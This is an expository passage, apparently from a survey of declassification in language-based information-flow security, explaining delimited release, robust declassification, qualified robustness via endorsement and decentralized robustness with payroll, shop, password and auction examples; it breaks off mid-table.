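Sabelfeld and Sands consider the definition very close to Mantel and Sands's, but less fine-grained. Brackets cover one assignment, whereas a flow block can contain any amount of code, so `report := salary_carla` would pass anywhere inside it. Some later work also limits what is released. Askarov, Barthe and colleagues (2008), in *Report on safe information release*, describe delimited non-disclosure, in which `declassify e : τ in c` releases the expression e to level τ while c runs. Mantel and Reinhard (2007), in *Controlling the What and Where of Declassification in Language-Based Security*, combine a policy on what is released with a revised Mantel–Sands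 condition, under which adding brackets can no longer make a secure program insecure.

Code locality is harder to pin down than it looks. Sabelfeld and Sands give a program that tests one secret and then releases one of two others. With salaries, it becomes:

```
if salary_alice = 30 then [published := salary_bob]
else [published := salary_carla]
```

Both assignments are in brackets. A program like this is secure under Mads Dam's definition, which lets a program change a variable's security level as it runs, but not under Mantel and Sands's.

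The problem is the test on Alice's salary, which is an ordinary step and so may not release anything. Suppose Alice earns 30 in one run and 40 in another. After the test, the first run still has to publish Bob's salary and the second Carla's. Mantel and Sands compare these two remainders from every pair of matching states, including a pair in which all the salaries are identical. If Bob earns 50 and Carla 70 in both states, one remainder prints 50 and the other 70. The outputs differ even though the salaries are the same, so the program fails. Anyone who already knows what Bob and Carla earn can tell from the published number whether Alice earns 30.

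To pass, the program has to release the result of the test openly:

```
[test := (salary_alice = 30)]
if test then [published := salary_bob]
else [published := salary_carla]
```

Here `test` is a public variable. The two definitions differ on whether permission to release a value includes permission to reveal how the program chose it. Sabelfeld and Sands remark that Dam's definition arguably has less code locality than Mantel and Sands's, though they note that Dam sees this differently. The stricter definition is safer for a reviewer who reads only the bracketed lines. In the first program, for example, those lines mention Bob and Carla, but the leak is about Alice.

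### Release that takes too long or rarely happens

Policies on when a release may happen are more varied. Some limit how quickly an attacker can get a secret, some limit how often a leak occurs, and others specify what must happen before a release.

Dennis Volpano and Geoffrey Smith's relative secrecy is one of the policies on speed. It requires that an attacker cannot learn a whole n-bit secret in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A program that answers threshold tests violates this policy, because an attacker can use them to find an n-bit number in n steps. Finding it with equality tests can take 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which grows faster than any power of n. At a billion equality tests a second, finding a random 64-bit password could take nearly 600 years.

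The condition describes how the time needed to find a secret grows with the secret's length, so it guarantees nothing for a short one. Relative secrecy makes sense for passwords and encryption keys, but it would not protect Carla, because a computer could try every likely salary in an instant. It also covers only the secret as a whole, so it does not by itself stop a program from publishing half of a long password, as long as the other half remains too hard to find.

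A related approach, which Sabelfeld and Sands trace to Peeter Laud and to John Mitchell and colleagues, requires noninterference only against attackers with polynomial computing power. Such an attacker cannot reverse encryption without the key, so this approach, unlike delimited release, distinguishes publishing an encrypted salary file from publishing the original.

Other definitions allow a leak if it is unlikely enough. In approximate noninterference, a system is secure if the chance that an attacker can tell two secrets apart is below some small constant ε. Sabelfeld and Sands tentatively classify this under "when" because it limits how often secrets leak. Askarov and colleagues note that an attacker may still learn something useful by running the program enough times. If ε is one in a thousand and the runs are independent, a thousand runs could give the attacker up to a 63% chance of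 succeeding at least once. The guarantee is therefore weak without a limit on the number of runs, like the limit on login attempts.

### Release after an event

The shop that sells a file needs a policy about order: first the payment, then the file. Stephen Chong and Andrew Myers proposed one in 2004 under the name noninterference until. A label in their system can include conditions. The label

secret –paid→ public

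means that the program may declassify the data from secret to public, and that the condition `paid` must hold when it does so. Conditions can be statements about the program's variables, and a label can contain several steps. The company could label its average

secret –closed→ staff –announced→ public,

so that employees may see it when the year's accounts are closed and everyone else after the announcement.

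Delimited release can only partly express the shop's policy, because the value of the escape hatch is fixed when the program starts. If the customer pays while the program is running, the program is not allowed to deliver the file. Chong and Myers check the condition at the point of release, as a shop would.

Mads Dam and Pablo Giambiagi designed admissibility for programs that implement security protocols. A protocol description lists which messages to send, in which order and with what encryption, and they use it to specify what the program may release and when. A program is admissible if the system's behaviour stays the same under systematic permutations of the secrets. Roughly, if the protocol permits release only through a function f, we swap one possible secret for another and adjust f to return the same results as before. If an observer can still see a change, information must have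 leaked by some route other than f.

A program that outputs f(h), where h is secret, is admissible because its output is unchanged after the swap and the adjustment. A program that outputs h directly is not admissible, and Sabelfeld and Sands point out that this holds even when f is the identity function and the two programs print the same thing. Admissibility avoids the problem that reversible functions cause for delimited release because it depends on how a program computes its output, so of two programs with identical behaviour, one can be admissible and the other not.

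### The payroll program under three policies

Suppose the company adopts one policy of each kind. For content, it uses delimited release with a single escape hatch, the average of the three salaries. For place, it uses the Mantel–Sands condition, with one exception that allows flow from payroll to the report. For time, it uses a Chong–Myers label that lets the program release payroll data only when a variable `closed` is true. Outsiders can read both the report and the error log.

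| What the program does | Content | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the average in the report after the accounts close | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Puts Carla's salary in the report after the accounts close | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Puts the average in the error log after the accounts close | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Puts the average in the report before the accounts close | Accept | Accept | Reject |
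| Puts the average in the report once `closed` is true, but visitors to the website can set `closed` | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Each of the three middle programs breaks one policy and satisfies the other two, so no policy can replace another. The last program satisfies all three, but anyone with a web browser can set `closed` to true in March and make the company publish its average before the year ends.

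## 2001–2004: Robust declassification, which denies attackers control over release

The visitor who sets `closed` in March causes the payroll program to run its `declassify` early, on a line that a reviewer may have approved. Rules restricting who may declassify, which are older than robust declassification, don't prevent this because they check the authority of the program that makes a release but not who influenced it.

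### Authority to declassify

Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, wanted people to control the release of their own data without going through a central authority. Their labels name principals, which are users, groups or roles. Each label lists the owners of a value (the principals whose data went into it) and, for each owner, the readers whom that owner allows. Alice's salary might have the label {Alice: Alice, payroll}. The total of the three salaries then has the label

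{Alice: Alice, payroll; Bob: Bob, payroll; Carla: Carla, payroll}.

A reader must appear on every owner's list, so the payroll office may read the total but Alice may not.

Any program may make a label stricter, but only a program with the right to act for Carla may add a reader to her list or remove her policy. The payroll program therefore needs authority from all three employees to publish the average. If it acts only for Alice and Bob, the average keeps Carla's restriction.

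Myers and Liskov illustrate the rule with a password checker. A procedure compares a client's guess with a password database that belongs to a principal called the checker. The yes-or-no answer depends on the database, so its label includes the checker's restriction, and the client can't read it yet. The procedure then tests whether it may act for the checker. If so, it removes the restriction from the answer but not from the passwords. Myers and Liskov acknowledge that a client could still find a password by exhaustive search, and they leave it to the procedure's author to decide whether leaking one bit per call is acceptable.

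Their rule determines who may execute a `declassify`, but an authorized program can still take instructions from someone with no authority at all. Jia, in *Information Flow Type Systems*, gives a short example, which looks like this with salaries:

```
debug := false
setDebug(f):  debug := f
main():       if debug then published := declassify(total / 3, public)
```

The employees have authorized this program to publish the average, and it checks the `debug` flag before doing so. But anyone can call `setDebug` to set the flag to true and make the program publish. Myers and Liskov made programmers mark every declassification explicitly because they knew that legal releases could be unintended. The marking helps a reviewer find the last line of the example, but the fault lies in letting anyone change `debug`, not in that line.

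According to Sabelfeld and Sands, the key concern about ownership-based rules in general is that they give no assurance that attackers cannot abuse a release. Myers and colleagues explain that access control can stop an attacker from declassifying data directly, whereas robustness also stops the attacker from influencing the declassification.

### A passive and an active attacker

In *Robust declassification* (2001), Zdancewic and Myers proposed the condition for state-transition systems, which describe a computer as a set of states and the steps between them. They compared a passive attacker, who only watches the public part of the system, with an active attacker, who also interferes with it. Declassification is robust if the active attacker can learn no more about the secrets than the passive attacker can.

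In the version that Sabelfeld and Sands give, the comparison involves two starting states that differ only in their secrets. If a passive attacker cannot tell them apart, no active attacker may be able to either. With S for the system left alone and S[a] for the system under attack a, this becomes

S(s₁) ≈ S(s₂) implies S[a](s₁) ≈ S[a](s₂), for every attack a.

Noninterference would require S(s₁) ≈ S(s₂) for every such pair. Robust declassification allows S(s₁) and S(s₂) to differ, so the system may release information. It restricts only the pairs that look the same when nobody interferes.

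Suppose the payroll program normally averages all three salaries but takes its list of employees from a public web page. Salaries of 30, 50 and 70 and salaries of 30, 60 and 60 both average 50, so a passive attacker can't tell them apart. The program is not robust, because an active attacker who deletes everyone but Bob from the list sees 50 in the first case and 60 in the second.

Myers and colleagues point out that robustness makes a system's releases easier to review. To judge whether they are acceptable, a reviewer has to study only what the system releases when the attacker does nothing, because no attack reveals more.

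One limitation of the 2001 model is that untrusted code appears only during an attack. Many real systems contain untrusted code from the start, such as a downloaded plug-in or a component that runs on someone else's computer, which makes it less obvious what the system "left alone" should mean.

### Programs with holes

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic adapted the condition to programs in *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (2004), and Myers and colleagues published a fuller version in 2006. They represent a program as trusted code with holes, marked [•], where an attacker may insert code. If C[•] is the trusted code, C[a] is the complete program with the attack a in the hole. If a program has several holes, an attack consists of one piece of code for each.

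A passive attacker is now someone who leaves the program's original untrusted code in the holes, and an active attacker is someone who replaces it with code that behaves differently. Robustness depends only on the trusted code, because an attacker can replace whatever the holes originally contained.

This arrangement matches Jif/split, the system that inspired the work, which divides an ordinary program into fragments that run on different computers, according to how far the owners of the data trust each one. A fragment on an untrusted computer is a hole. The attacker can also be an ordinary user. In the payroll program, we can treat whatever a visitor does to the web page as code in a hole.

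If an attacker's code could copy Carla's salary straight to the web page, the trusted code could not protect it. Myers and colleagues therefore consider only fair attacks. A fair attack may do nothing, or it may assign values, branch and loop, but it reads and writes only public untrusted variables and contains no `declassify`. It can leak a secret only by exploiting what the trusted code does.

They argue that this is realistic in two settings. On a single machine, a checker can examine the attacker's code before running it. In a distributed system, attackers can run anything they like on their own computers, but that code has limited power over the computers running the trusted parts.

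The trusted code C[•] is robust if, for all starting states s₁ and s₂ and all fair attacks a and a′,

C[a](s₁) ≅ C[a](s₂) implies C[a′](s₁) ≈ C[a′](s₂).

Here ≅ means that both runs finish and look the same to the public, and ≈ means that they look the same if both finish. Two runs look the same if their public variables start with the same values and then go through the same changes in the same order, regardless of timing. A program that copies Carla's salary into a public variable and then overwrites that variable with 0 has therefore still revealed the salary.

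In other words, if there is any attack under which the attacker can't tell two states apart, no other attack may allow it. The definition compares every attack with every other attack, and the passive attacker gets no special role. Myers and colleagues explain this choice with a program much like the following, where `hold` is public and untrusted:

```
hold := 1
[•]
while hold > 0 do skip
if hold = 0 then published := declassify(total / 3, public)
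```

If the hole is empty, the program loops forever and never publishes the average. A definition that compared other attacks only with the empty one would accept the program, because it would have no completed run to compare them with. But an attacker can decide whether the release happens, since setting `hold` to −1 makes the program finish without publishing anything and setting it to 0 makes it publish the average. The full definition rejects the program by comparing these two attacks, with the first as a and the second as a′.

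### Four runs of the payroll program

The definition involves two starting states and two attacks, so a single test of it requires four runs. In this version of the payroll program, `group` is the list of people to include, and it is public and untrusted:

```
[•]
published := declassify(average(group), public)
```

Alice earns 30 and Carla earns 70. Bob earns 50 in one starting state and 60 in the other. One attack sets `group` to Alice and Carla, and the other sets it to Bob alone.

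| Attacker's choice of group | Published if Bob earns 50 | Published if Bob earns 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carla | 50 | 50 |
| Bob | 50 | 60 |

An attacker who picks Alice and Carla sees 50 in both states and learns nothing about Bob. Robustness then requires that no other attack distinguish the two states, but picking Bob alone does, so the program is not robust.

The test is whether an attack changes which secrets the attacker can tell apart, so the runs to compare are the two in each row of the table. The attacker's change to `group` is visible to the public, but it is the same in both runs, so it doesn't count as a leak. Differences in output between the two attacks don't matter either.

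Now suppose the payroll office chooses the group and `group` is trusted, so no fair attack can change it. The attacker can still change other things, such as a comment on the web page.

| Office's choice of group | Attack | Published if Bob earns 50 | Published if Bob earns 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Carla | None | 50 | 50 |
| Alice and Carla | Rewrite the comment | 50 | 50 |
| Bob | None | 50 | 60 |
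| Bob | Rewrite the comment | 50 | 60 |

The program is robust whichever group the office picks. If it picks Alice and Carla, no attack reveals anything about Bob. If it picks Bob, every attack reveals his salary, so no attack hides the difference and the definition requires nothing. The attacker would have learned Bob's salary anyway by reading the web page.

### Why the two sides treat termination differently

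The condition before "implies" holds only for runs that finish, and the condition after it does not apply to runs that don't. The definition would fail if either condition treated unfinished runs the way the other does.

The condition before "implies" requires both runs to finish, which excludes attacks that fill the hole with an endless loop. Chong and Myers call such attacks inept in *Decentralized Robustness*. Under an endless loop, neither run reaches the line that publishes. If the condition also ignored unfinished runs, the two runs would therefore count as looking the same whatever the salaries were. The definition would then require every other attack to hide all differences between salaries, which amounts to noninterference. The payroll program would fail even with a trusted choice of group, because some attacker could choose to learn nothing.

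If the condition after "implies" required both runs to finish, the endless loop would violate it. Any attack that finishes would satisfy the first condition for two identical starting states, so almost every program with a hole would fail, including programs that release nothing.

Because the definition ignores unfinished runs, any program that never terminates satisfies it automatically, including the many servers designed to run indefinitely. Askarov and Myers later pointed out this drawback.

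### Checking programs automatically

Nobody can test every pair of attacks, so Myers and colleagues wrote rules that a compiler can check. The ordinary rules on assignments, branches and the program-counter label (pc) stay the same. Their rule for v := declassify(e, ℓ), which gives the value of e the new label ℓ, has three parts:

- ℓ ⊕ pc → label(v). This is the usual check on an assignment, applied to the new label instead of the old one.
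- ℓ and label(e) have the same integrity. A release may lower secrecy, but it must not turn untrusted data into trusted data along the way.
- label(e) and pc are both trusted. Only trusted data may leave, and only trusted data may determine whether the program reaches this line.

Two of the earlier programs now fail. The average over an untrusted `group` is untrusted because it combines trusted salaries with an untrusted list. The program that waits for `closed` releases trusted data, but if visitors can set `closed`, the pc on the publishing line is untrusted. If only the accounts department can set it, the same line passes.

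Holes have a rule of their own: the pc must be public wherever a hole appears. Consider a program that reads

```
if salary_carla > 60 then [•]
```

An attacker could fill the hole with `seen := 1`, where `seen` is a public untrusted variable. The attacker would then learn whether Carla earns more than 60, even though the program contains no `declassify`.

### A gap in the earlier rule

Zdancewic (2003), in *A Type System for Robust Declassification*, had already proposed a rule that required a trusted pc but put no requirement on the data. In his lecture slides, he gives the example of a sale in which Alice agrees to let Bob read a number once he has paid 10. The program tests a variable called `Paid` before it releases the number. The rule requires `Paid` to be a variable that Alice trusts, because otherwise Bob could set it himself. In the same slides, Zdancewic wonders whether the guarantee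 is weaker than needed and suggests also restricting which data a program may declassify.

Myers and colleagues give a program that shows why this extra restriction is needed. Suppose that Bob and Carla have typed salary corrections into the online form. The corrections are secret and untrusted, and so are `pick` and `draft`:

```
[•]
if pick then draft := form_bob else draft := form_carla
published := declassify(draft, public)
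```

The branch has ended by the last line, so the pc is public and trusted again, and Zdancewic's rule accepts the program. Suppose Bob's correction is 52 in both starting states and Carla's is 70 in one and 75 in the other. An attacker who sets `pick` to true sees 52 from either state, but setting it to false reveals 70 or 75, depending on the state. The attacker therefore chooses whose correction the program publishes. The 2004 rule rejects the program because `draft` is untrusted.

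These two attacks write to `pick`, which is secret, so they go slightly beyond fair attacks, which may write only to public untrusted variables. Myers and colleagues prove their results for a wider class that includes both attacks. The class consists of any code without `declassify` that passes the flow rules when it starts under a public, untrusted pc. Such code may overwrite secret untrusted data or copy it to another secret place, but can't copy it anywhere public.

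### Why the rules are sufficient

The main theorem of the 2006 text is that every program that passes the rules is robust. The proof starts from the fact that attack code cannot assign to trusted variables. The flow rules block these assignments because attack code runs under an untrusted pc, which only gets more restrictive inside branches. Trusted code can't put untrusted data into trusted variables either, even in programs that release secrets, because `declassify` leaves integrity unchanged. Trusted variables therefore go through the same values whichever attack fills the holes, provided that the runs finish.

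Next, take two starting states that look the same under an attack a, and replace a with another attack a′. The proof checks that each kind of statement keeps the two runs looking the same:

- An ordinary assignment to a public variable uses only public data, which is the same in both runs.
- A `declassify` uses only trusted data, so it releases the same value under a′ as it did under a. Under a, the two runs must have released equal values, or the attacker could have told them apart.
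- A branch that depends on a secret contains no assignments to public variables.
- A branch that depends on untrusted data contains no `declassify`, so ordinary noninterference applies inside it.
- A branch that depends only on public trusted data goes the same way in all four runs.

A loop is a repeated branch, and the proof unwinds it one pass at a time.

To apply this argument statement by statement, the proof requires that if the whole program looks the same under a, each part of it does too. This is true only because the definition covers every change to a public variable, not just the final values. Suppose a program publishes Carla's salary, has a hole, and then sets `published` back to 0. If the public could see only the final values, an attacker who did nothing would learn nothing, but one who copied `published` into another variable would learn the salary. The program would not be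 robust, even though it passes the rules. When every change is visible, both attackers learn the salary, so the contradiction disappears.

The rules can't accept every robust program. Suppose that a visitor can tick a box, and the program publishes the average whether or not the box is ticked:

```
if box then published := declassify(total / 3, public)
else published := declassify(total / 3, public)
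```

The visitor has no influence over what the program releases, so the program is robust, but the rules reject it because the pc is untrusted in both branches. A programmer can fix this by removing the pointless test, though such a test may be harder to spot in a larger program.

### Using a password checker to read a salary

Password checking is a natural target for laundering because it has to release something about a secret every time it runs. Myers and colleagues model the Unix method, in which the system stores a hash of each password combined with a public string called a salt. Their function `hash` combines a password with a salt, hashes the result and declassifies it. Their command `match` hashes a guess in the same way and records whether the hashes agree. Slightly simplified, the attack on a salary looks like this:

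```
[•]
match(hash(salary_carla, 0), 0, guess, result)
if result then answer := 1 else answer := 0
```

The program treats Carla's salary as a stored password and checks the attacker's guess against it. Suppose that Carla earns 70 in one starting state and 40 in the other. If the attacker sets `guess` to 0, it matches neither salary and `answer` is 0 in both states. If the attacker sets `guess` to 70, `answer` is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The program is not robust because the attacker's choice of `guess` determines whether the difference is revealed. The type rules reject the program because `match` would have to declassify a hash of `guess`, which is untrusted.

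A typical intransitive noninterference policy accepts the same program because the salary reaches the public through an approved component, the password checker, and the policy requires nothing more. It does not account for where the guess came from, and Myers and colleagues conclude that the two conditions capture different aspects of safe release.

An attacker might also launder a secret by replacing a stored password with it. *Secure Typed Languages* (2019), notes from a lecture by Myers, describes an attacker who does this and then tests guesses against the stored value. The attacker doesn't need to be able to read the secret to put it there.

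The rules prevent this in the procedure that updates passwords. The procedure takes the old and new passwords, checks the old one, and stores a hash of the new one. Both passwords must be trusted. If the new password were untrusted, the procedure would declassify a hash of data an attacker might have chosen. If the old one were untrusted, an attacker might have decided whether the hash was declassified at all.

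The same requirement also rules out some useful programs. Anyone can type a guess into a login page, so the guess is untrusted, and the rules reject a program that hashes it and reports whether it matches the stored hash. To accept ordinary logins, Myers and colleagues had to let programmers endorse untrusted input, which weakens the guarantee.

### When every user is a possible attacker

All of these definitions assume one attacker, described by what they can read and change. This is enough for a company protecting its payroll from outsiders, but when people who don't trust each other share a system, each has a different idea of who the attacker is.

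Chong and Myers describe a program that runs ten auctions in a row. In each auction, Alice and Bob submit secret bids, and the program declassifies them once both are in and computes the winner. Alice wants to be sure that Bob can't make the program reveal her bid before he submits his own, since he could then always win with the lowest bid that beats hers. She also wants to be sure that he can't replace her stored bid with another secret, such as her credit card number or her bid in the next auction, because the program would then publish it. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both may worry about the auctioneer.

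Their solution extends the ownership labels of Myers and Liskov so that an owner can state who may have influenced a value, as well as who may read it. For any two principals, the labels then determine what each believes the other can read and change. Chong and Myers require a program to be robust against every principal, rather than against an attacker chosen in advance, and they prove that their version of the type rules guarantees this. They also added the rules to Jif, a version of Java with information-flow labels.

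In the auction, the program passes only if neither bidder can influence the stored bids or the point at which the program opens them. Alice therefore labels her bid to show that only the auctioneer may read it and only the auctioneer may have influenced it. Bob accepts her bid on the same terms in his label. As in 1997, ownership determines who may release the bid, but robustness also requires that the other bidder can't affect the release.

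### Leaks that count as intended

Robust declassification puts no limit on what a program releases if attackers can't influence the release. This program passes the type rules:

```
published := declassify(salary_carla, public)
```

The salary and the pc are both trusted. Whatever an attacker does, the program publishes 70 if Carla earns 70 and 75 if she earns 75, so every attack reveals the same information. Sabelfeld and Sands state more generally that robust declassification accepts any leak as intended unless an active attacker may affect it. If everything in a program is trusted, every release is robust, including one that publishes the whole payroll.

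Like delimited release, robust declassification does not depend on how hard it is to work out the secret from the released value, so a program that publishes a hash of Carla's salary counts as robust.

In other cases the two conditions disagree. Delimited release rejects the payroll program that overwrites Bob's and Carla's salaries with Alice's before taking the average, but robust declassification accepts it as long as the overwriting happens in trusted code. Delimited release accepts the program that reads its list of employees from a public web page, but robust declassification rejects it.

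Myers and colleagues present robustness as a partial solution and suggest using it alongside policies on what a program may release. They also expect it to help check those policies, since even a precise one can have subtle vulnerabilities when an attacker supplies some of the input.

Neither condition can establish that a release is a good idea. In the 2019 lecture notes, a payroll program adds random noise to the average salary before declassifying it, so that the published number reveals little about any one employee. The program would pass the robustness rules with or without the noise. The justification for the release comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a published statistic can reveal about one person's data. According to the notes, the reasons for a release depend on the application, and a type system can't be expected to check them.

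## 2004–2006: Letting untrusted input influence a release by endorsement

Like a login page, a shop has to act on input from strangers. Suppose the shop sells two secret files and each customer chooses one. Myers and colleagues use a program of this kind to show that robust declassification is too strict for some systems. Leaving out the payment, it reads:

```
[•]
if choice = 1 then sold := declassify(file_1, public)
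else sold := declassify(file_2, public)
```

The customer's code fills the hole and sets `choice`, which is public and untrusted. The shop's owner doesn't mind which file a paying customer takes, so the program does what the owner wants. Suppose file 1 contains 7 in both starting states, while file 2 contains 3 in one and 4 in the other.

| Customer's choice | Sold if file 2 contains 3 | Sold if file 2 contains 4 |
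|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 7 | 7 |
| File 2 | 3 | 4 |

A customer who picks file 1 can't tell the two states apart, but one who picks file 2 can, so the program is not robust. The table has the same pattern as the one for the payroll program that takes its list of employees from a web page. The shop intends customers to choose a file, but the company never intended visitors to choose whose salaries to average. Nothing in the programs' labels or behaviour reflects this difference, so the programmer has to state it.

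### Treating an endorsed value as arbitrary

The programmer states it with `endorse`:

```
[•]
pick := endorse(choice, trusted)
if pick = 1 then sold := declassify(file_1, public)
else sold := declassify(file_2, public)
```

Here `pick` is public and trusted. The type rules would also accept the program if the programmer labeled `choice` as trusted, but that label would be false and would cover every use of the variable. An endorsement covers only one use, and a reviewer can find it.

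This program still violates the strict definition because the customer's choice reaches the `declassify` through `pick`. According to *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025), enforcing strict robustness therefore means prohibiting endorsement.

In 2004, Myers and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, qualified robustness. In the definition, `endorse` ignores its input and can return any value, but when the shop runs the program, `endorse` still returns the customer's real choice. They took the idea from Joshi and Leino, who had used a similar device, called "havoc", to model confidentiality.

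Under this reading, a program has a set of possible runs from each starting state, one for each value that `endorse` might return. Two sets look the same to the public (≈) if every finishing run in one set has a finishing run in the other that looks the same, and vice versa. They also count as looking the same if either set contains no finishing run. The stronger relation ≅ requires in addition that every run in both sets finish. With these new meanings, the definition reads exactly as before. For all starting states s₁ and s₂ and all fair attacks a and a′,

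C[a](s₁) ≅ C[a](s₂) implies C[a′](s₁) ≈ C[a′](s₂).

In the shop, the possible runs no longer depend on what the customer typed. If file 2 contains 3, the program either sets `pick` to 1 and sells 7, or sets `pick` to something else and sells 3. If file 2 contains 4, the second possibility sells 4 instead. These two sets of possible runs differ under every attack, so the definition imposes no requirement on this pair of states. If each file has the same contents in both states, the sets match under every attack. The customer's choice doesn't affect the comparison in either case, so the program satisfies qualified robustness.

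### Who decides to endorse

The type rule for v := endorse(e, ℓ) has three parts:

- ℓ ⊕ pc → label(v). This is the usual check on an assignment, applied to the new label.
- ℓ and label(e) have the same secrecy. Endorsement must not release anything.
- label(e) is untrusted and ℓ is trusted.

Attack code may not contain `endorse`. The rule for `declassify` requires trusted data, but the rule for `endorse` can't, since endorsement is meant to accept untrusted data. It can still prevent an attacker from deciding whether the endorsement happens. The assignment check does this because under an untrusted pc the label ℓ ⊕ pc is also untrusted, so the result can't go into a trusted variable. Chong and Myers require a trusted pc as a separate condition.

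Myers and colleagues give a program that the rule rejects. With the `closed` variable from the payroll program, it looks like this:

```
[•]
if box then closed := endorse(form, trusted)
if closed then published := declassify(total / 3, public)
```

Visitors to the website control both `box` and `form`. The variable `closed` is trusted and starts out false. Suppose the average salary is 50 in one starting state and 60 in the other. If a visitor leaves the box unticked, the program skips the endorsement and publishes nothing in either state. If the visitor ticks it, `endorse` may return true, so the program can publish 50 in the first state but not in the second. Whether the output can reveal the difference between the states depends on the attack, so the program doesn't satisfy qualified robustness. The type rule rejects the program because the test on `box` makes the pc untrusted at the endorsement.

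Now remove the test:

```
[•]
closed := endorse(form, trusted)
if closed then published := declassify(total / 3, public)
```

This version passes, although a visitor can still make the company publish its average in March by entering "true" in the form. By endorsing the form, the programmer declares that any answer is acceptable, and the rules provide no way to check whether the company agrees. A shop's program that endorsed a customer's own claim to have paid would also pass.

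Myers and colleagues proved that every program that passes the extended rules satisfies qualified robustness. Their proof for strict robustness relied on trusted variables going through the same values under every attack, which is no longer true once untrusted input can enter those variables. For qualified robustness, they took two attacks and matched each finishing run under one with a run under the other, provided that the program always finishes under the other attack. Every endorsement returns the same value in both runs, so the trusted variables also go through the same values. The rest of the proof compares these matched runs.

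They also show that endorsement reveals no secrets by itself. A program that contains `endorse` but no `declassify` still satisfies a version of noninterference that compares sets of runs.

### Passwords and Battleship

The new operator let Myers and colleagues drop the requirement that the old and new passwords both be trusted when a user changes a password. The procedure now endorses them first, on the grounds that anyone who knows the old password has the right to change it. Both passwords are secret as well as untrusted, and from 2017 onwards researchers restricted the endorsement of such input.

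The other example is the game of Battleship, in which two players secretly place ships on their own grids and take turns firing at squares on each other's. After each shot, the program must reveal whether it hit a ship. The opponent's shot determines which square the program reveals information about, so the game can't be strictly robust. The program therefore endorses each shot, since any shot is an acceptable move.

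The endorsement covers only the choice of square. For the game to work, the trusted code that processes the shot must also reveal only one square at a time. If that code released the whole grid after the first shot, the program would still satisfy the rules, because the grid and the pc are both trusted.

### The payroll program with an endorsed group

Suppose the payroll company decides to let visitors choose the group of employees to average, and a programmer endorses the choice:

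```
[•]
chosen := endorse(group, trusted)
published := declassify(average(chosen), public)
```

Without the endorsement, the program failed the strict definition because some choices of group revealed Bob's salary and others did not. Qualified robustness accounts for every group that `endorse` might return, whatever the visitor typed.

| Value of `chosen` | Published if Bob earns 50 | Published if Bob earns 60 |
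|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30 | 30 |
| Bob | 50 | 60 |
| Carla | 70 | 70 |
| Alice and Bob | 40 | 45 |
| Alice and Carla | 50 | 50 |
| Bob and Carla | 60 | 65 |
| All three | 50 | 53.3 |

Under an attack that picks Alice and Carla, there is now a possible run in which `chosen` is Bob and the program publishes 50. From the other starting state, the program can publish 50 only when `chosen` is Alice and Carla. The public can see `chosen`, so these runs don't match. The two sets therefore differ under every attack, and the definition accepts the program.

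The same reasoning applies to any two different salary lists. At least one employee's salary differs between them, and the run that selects only this employee shows the difference. The definition therefore never requires two different lists to look alike to a visitor, and it puts no limit on what the visitor can learn about individual salaries. A visitor who runs the program three times, with one name each time, gets 30, 50 and 70.

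A reviewer judging the program must therefore now consider every value the endorsed expression could take, not only what the program releases when the attacker does nothing.

A programmer can reduce this burden by testing the value after endorsing it:

```
[•]
chosen := endorse(group, trusted)
if chosen = everyone then published := declassify(average(chosen), public)
```

The test reads a trusted variable, so the pc stays trusted and the program passes the rules. The program can publish only the average of all three salaries. Salaries of 30, 50 and 70 now produce the same set of runs as salaries of 30, 60 and 60, so the definition again requires that no attack tell them apart. A visitor can decide whether the average appears but can't learn anything beyond it.

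However, a program can pass the type rules even if its test fails to hide what each person earns. Suppose the test only requires a group to contain at least two people. A visitor can ask for the average of each of the three pairs and get 40, 50 and 60. Alice and Bob then earn 80 together, Alice and Carla 100, and Bob and Carla 120. These sums add up to 300 and count everyone twice, so the total is 150 and Carla earns 150 − 80 = 70.

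Servers often check input before they endorse it. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, describe a service that must not release new data until an embargo ends. The requester supplies the time of the request, and could get the data early by giving a false time. Under one reasonable policy, the program checks that the time is already in the past, endorses it, and then compares it with the embargo. The 2004 rule rejects this order because the check on an untrusted time makes the pc untrusted. Later versions of Jif therefore added a construct for checked endorsement, and Askarov and Myers gave it a precise meaning.

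### A guarantee about possible runs

Askarov and Myers call the arbitrary-value treatment of `endorse` "somewhat ad-hoc". This treatment imitates what an attacker can do but doesn't directly describe how much control the attacker has over the release of secrets.

It also makes the guarantee possibilistic, meaning it concerns which runs could happen and ignores how likely they are. For each run from one starting state, some matching run from the other must exist, but the program may never take that run on the attacker's actual input. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) makes the same point, but notes that qualified robustness covers programs that endorse a value the attacker may have influenced and then declassify it, while the paper's own definition of robust declassification does not.

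Critics object that the guarantees of possibilistic definitions can weaken under refinement, when an implementation narrows down the possible runs. For example, suppose a program adds an arbitrary number to Carla's salary and publishes the result. If every number is possible, any published figure is consistent with any salary, but an implementation that always adds 0 publishes her salary. Qualified robustness can also miss leaks unrelated to the endorsed value because it counts runs that never happen in practice.

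### Two owners and two attackers

In the sealed-bid auction, Alice and Bob could each attack the other, so Chong and Myers state their condition separately for each principal, using the readers and influences that each owner lists in a label.

An owner's entries count only for that owner and for anyone the owner has authority to act for. Alice's list of readers does not restrict Bob's data, and her assurance that nobody has tampered with a value does not count for him. If Bob has made no entry, anyone may read the value and anyone may have influenced it, as far as he is concerned.

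Let readers(p, L) be the principals who, in p's view, may read data with the label L, and let writers(p, L) be those who may have influenced it. Suppose a `declassify` changes the label of some data from L to L′. Decentralized robustness requires that, for all principals p and q,

if q is in readers(p, L′) but not in readers(p, L), then q is in neither writers(p, L) nor writers(p, pc).

For each owner, this means that nobody who gains access to the owner's data through the release may have influenced the data or the decision to release it. The original type rule was stricter, because it required trusted data and a trusted pc even for releases that revealed nothing to the attacker.

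Suppose the auction program opens both bids when a public variable, `closing`, becomes true. Before that, only Alice and the auctioneer may read Alice's bid, and only Bob and the auctioneer may read Bob's. In the label of `closing`, Alice's entry names the auctioneer as the only other person who may have influenced the variable. Bob's entry names the auctioneer and Alice, because Alice can ask for the auction to end early.

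| Bid opened | Owner | Who gains access, in the owner's view | Who may have influenced `closing`, in the owner's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Alice | Everyone except Alice and the auctioneer | Alice and the auctioneer | Accept |
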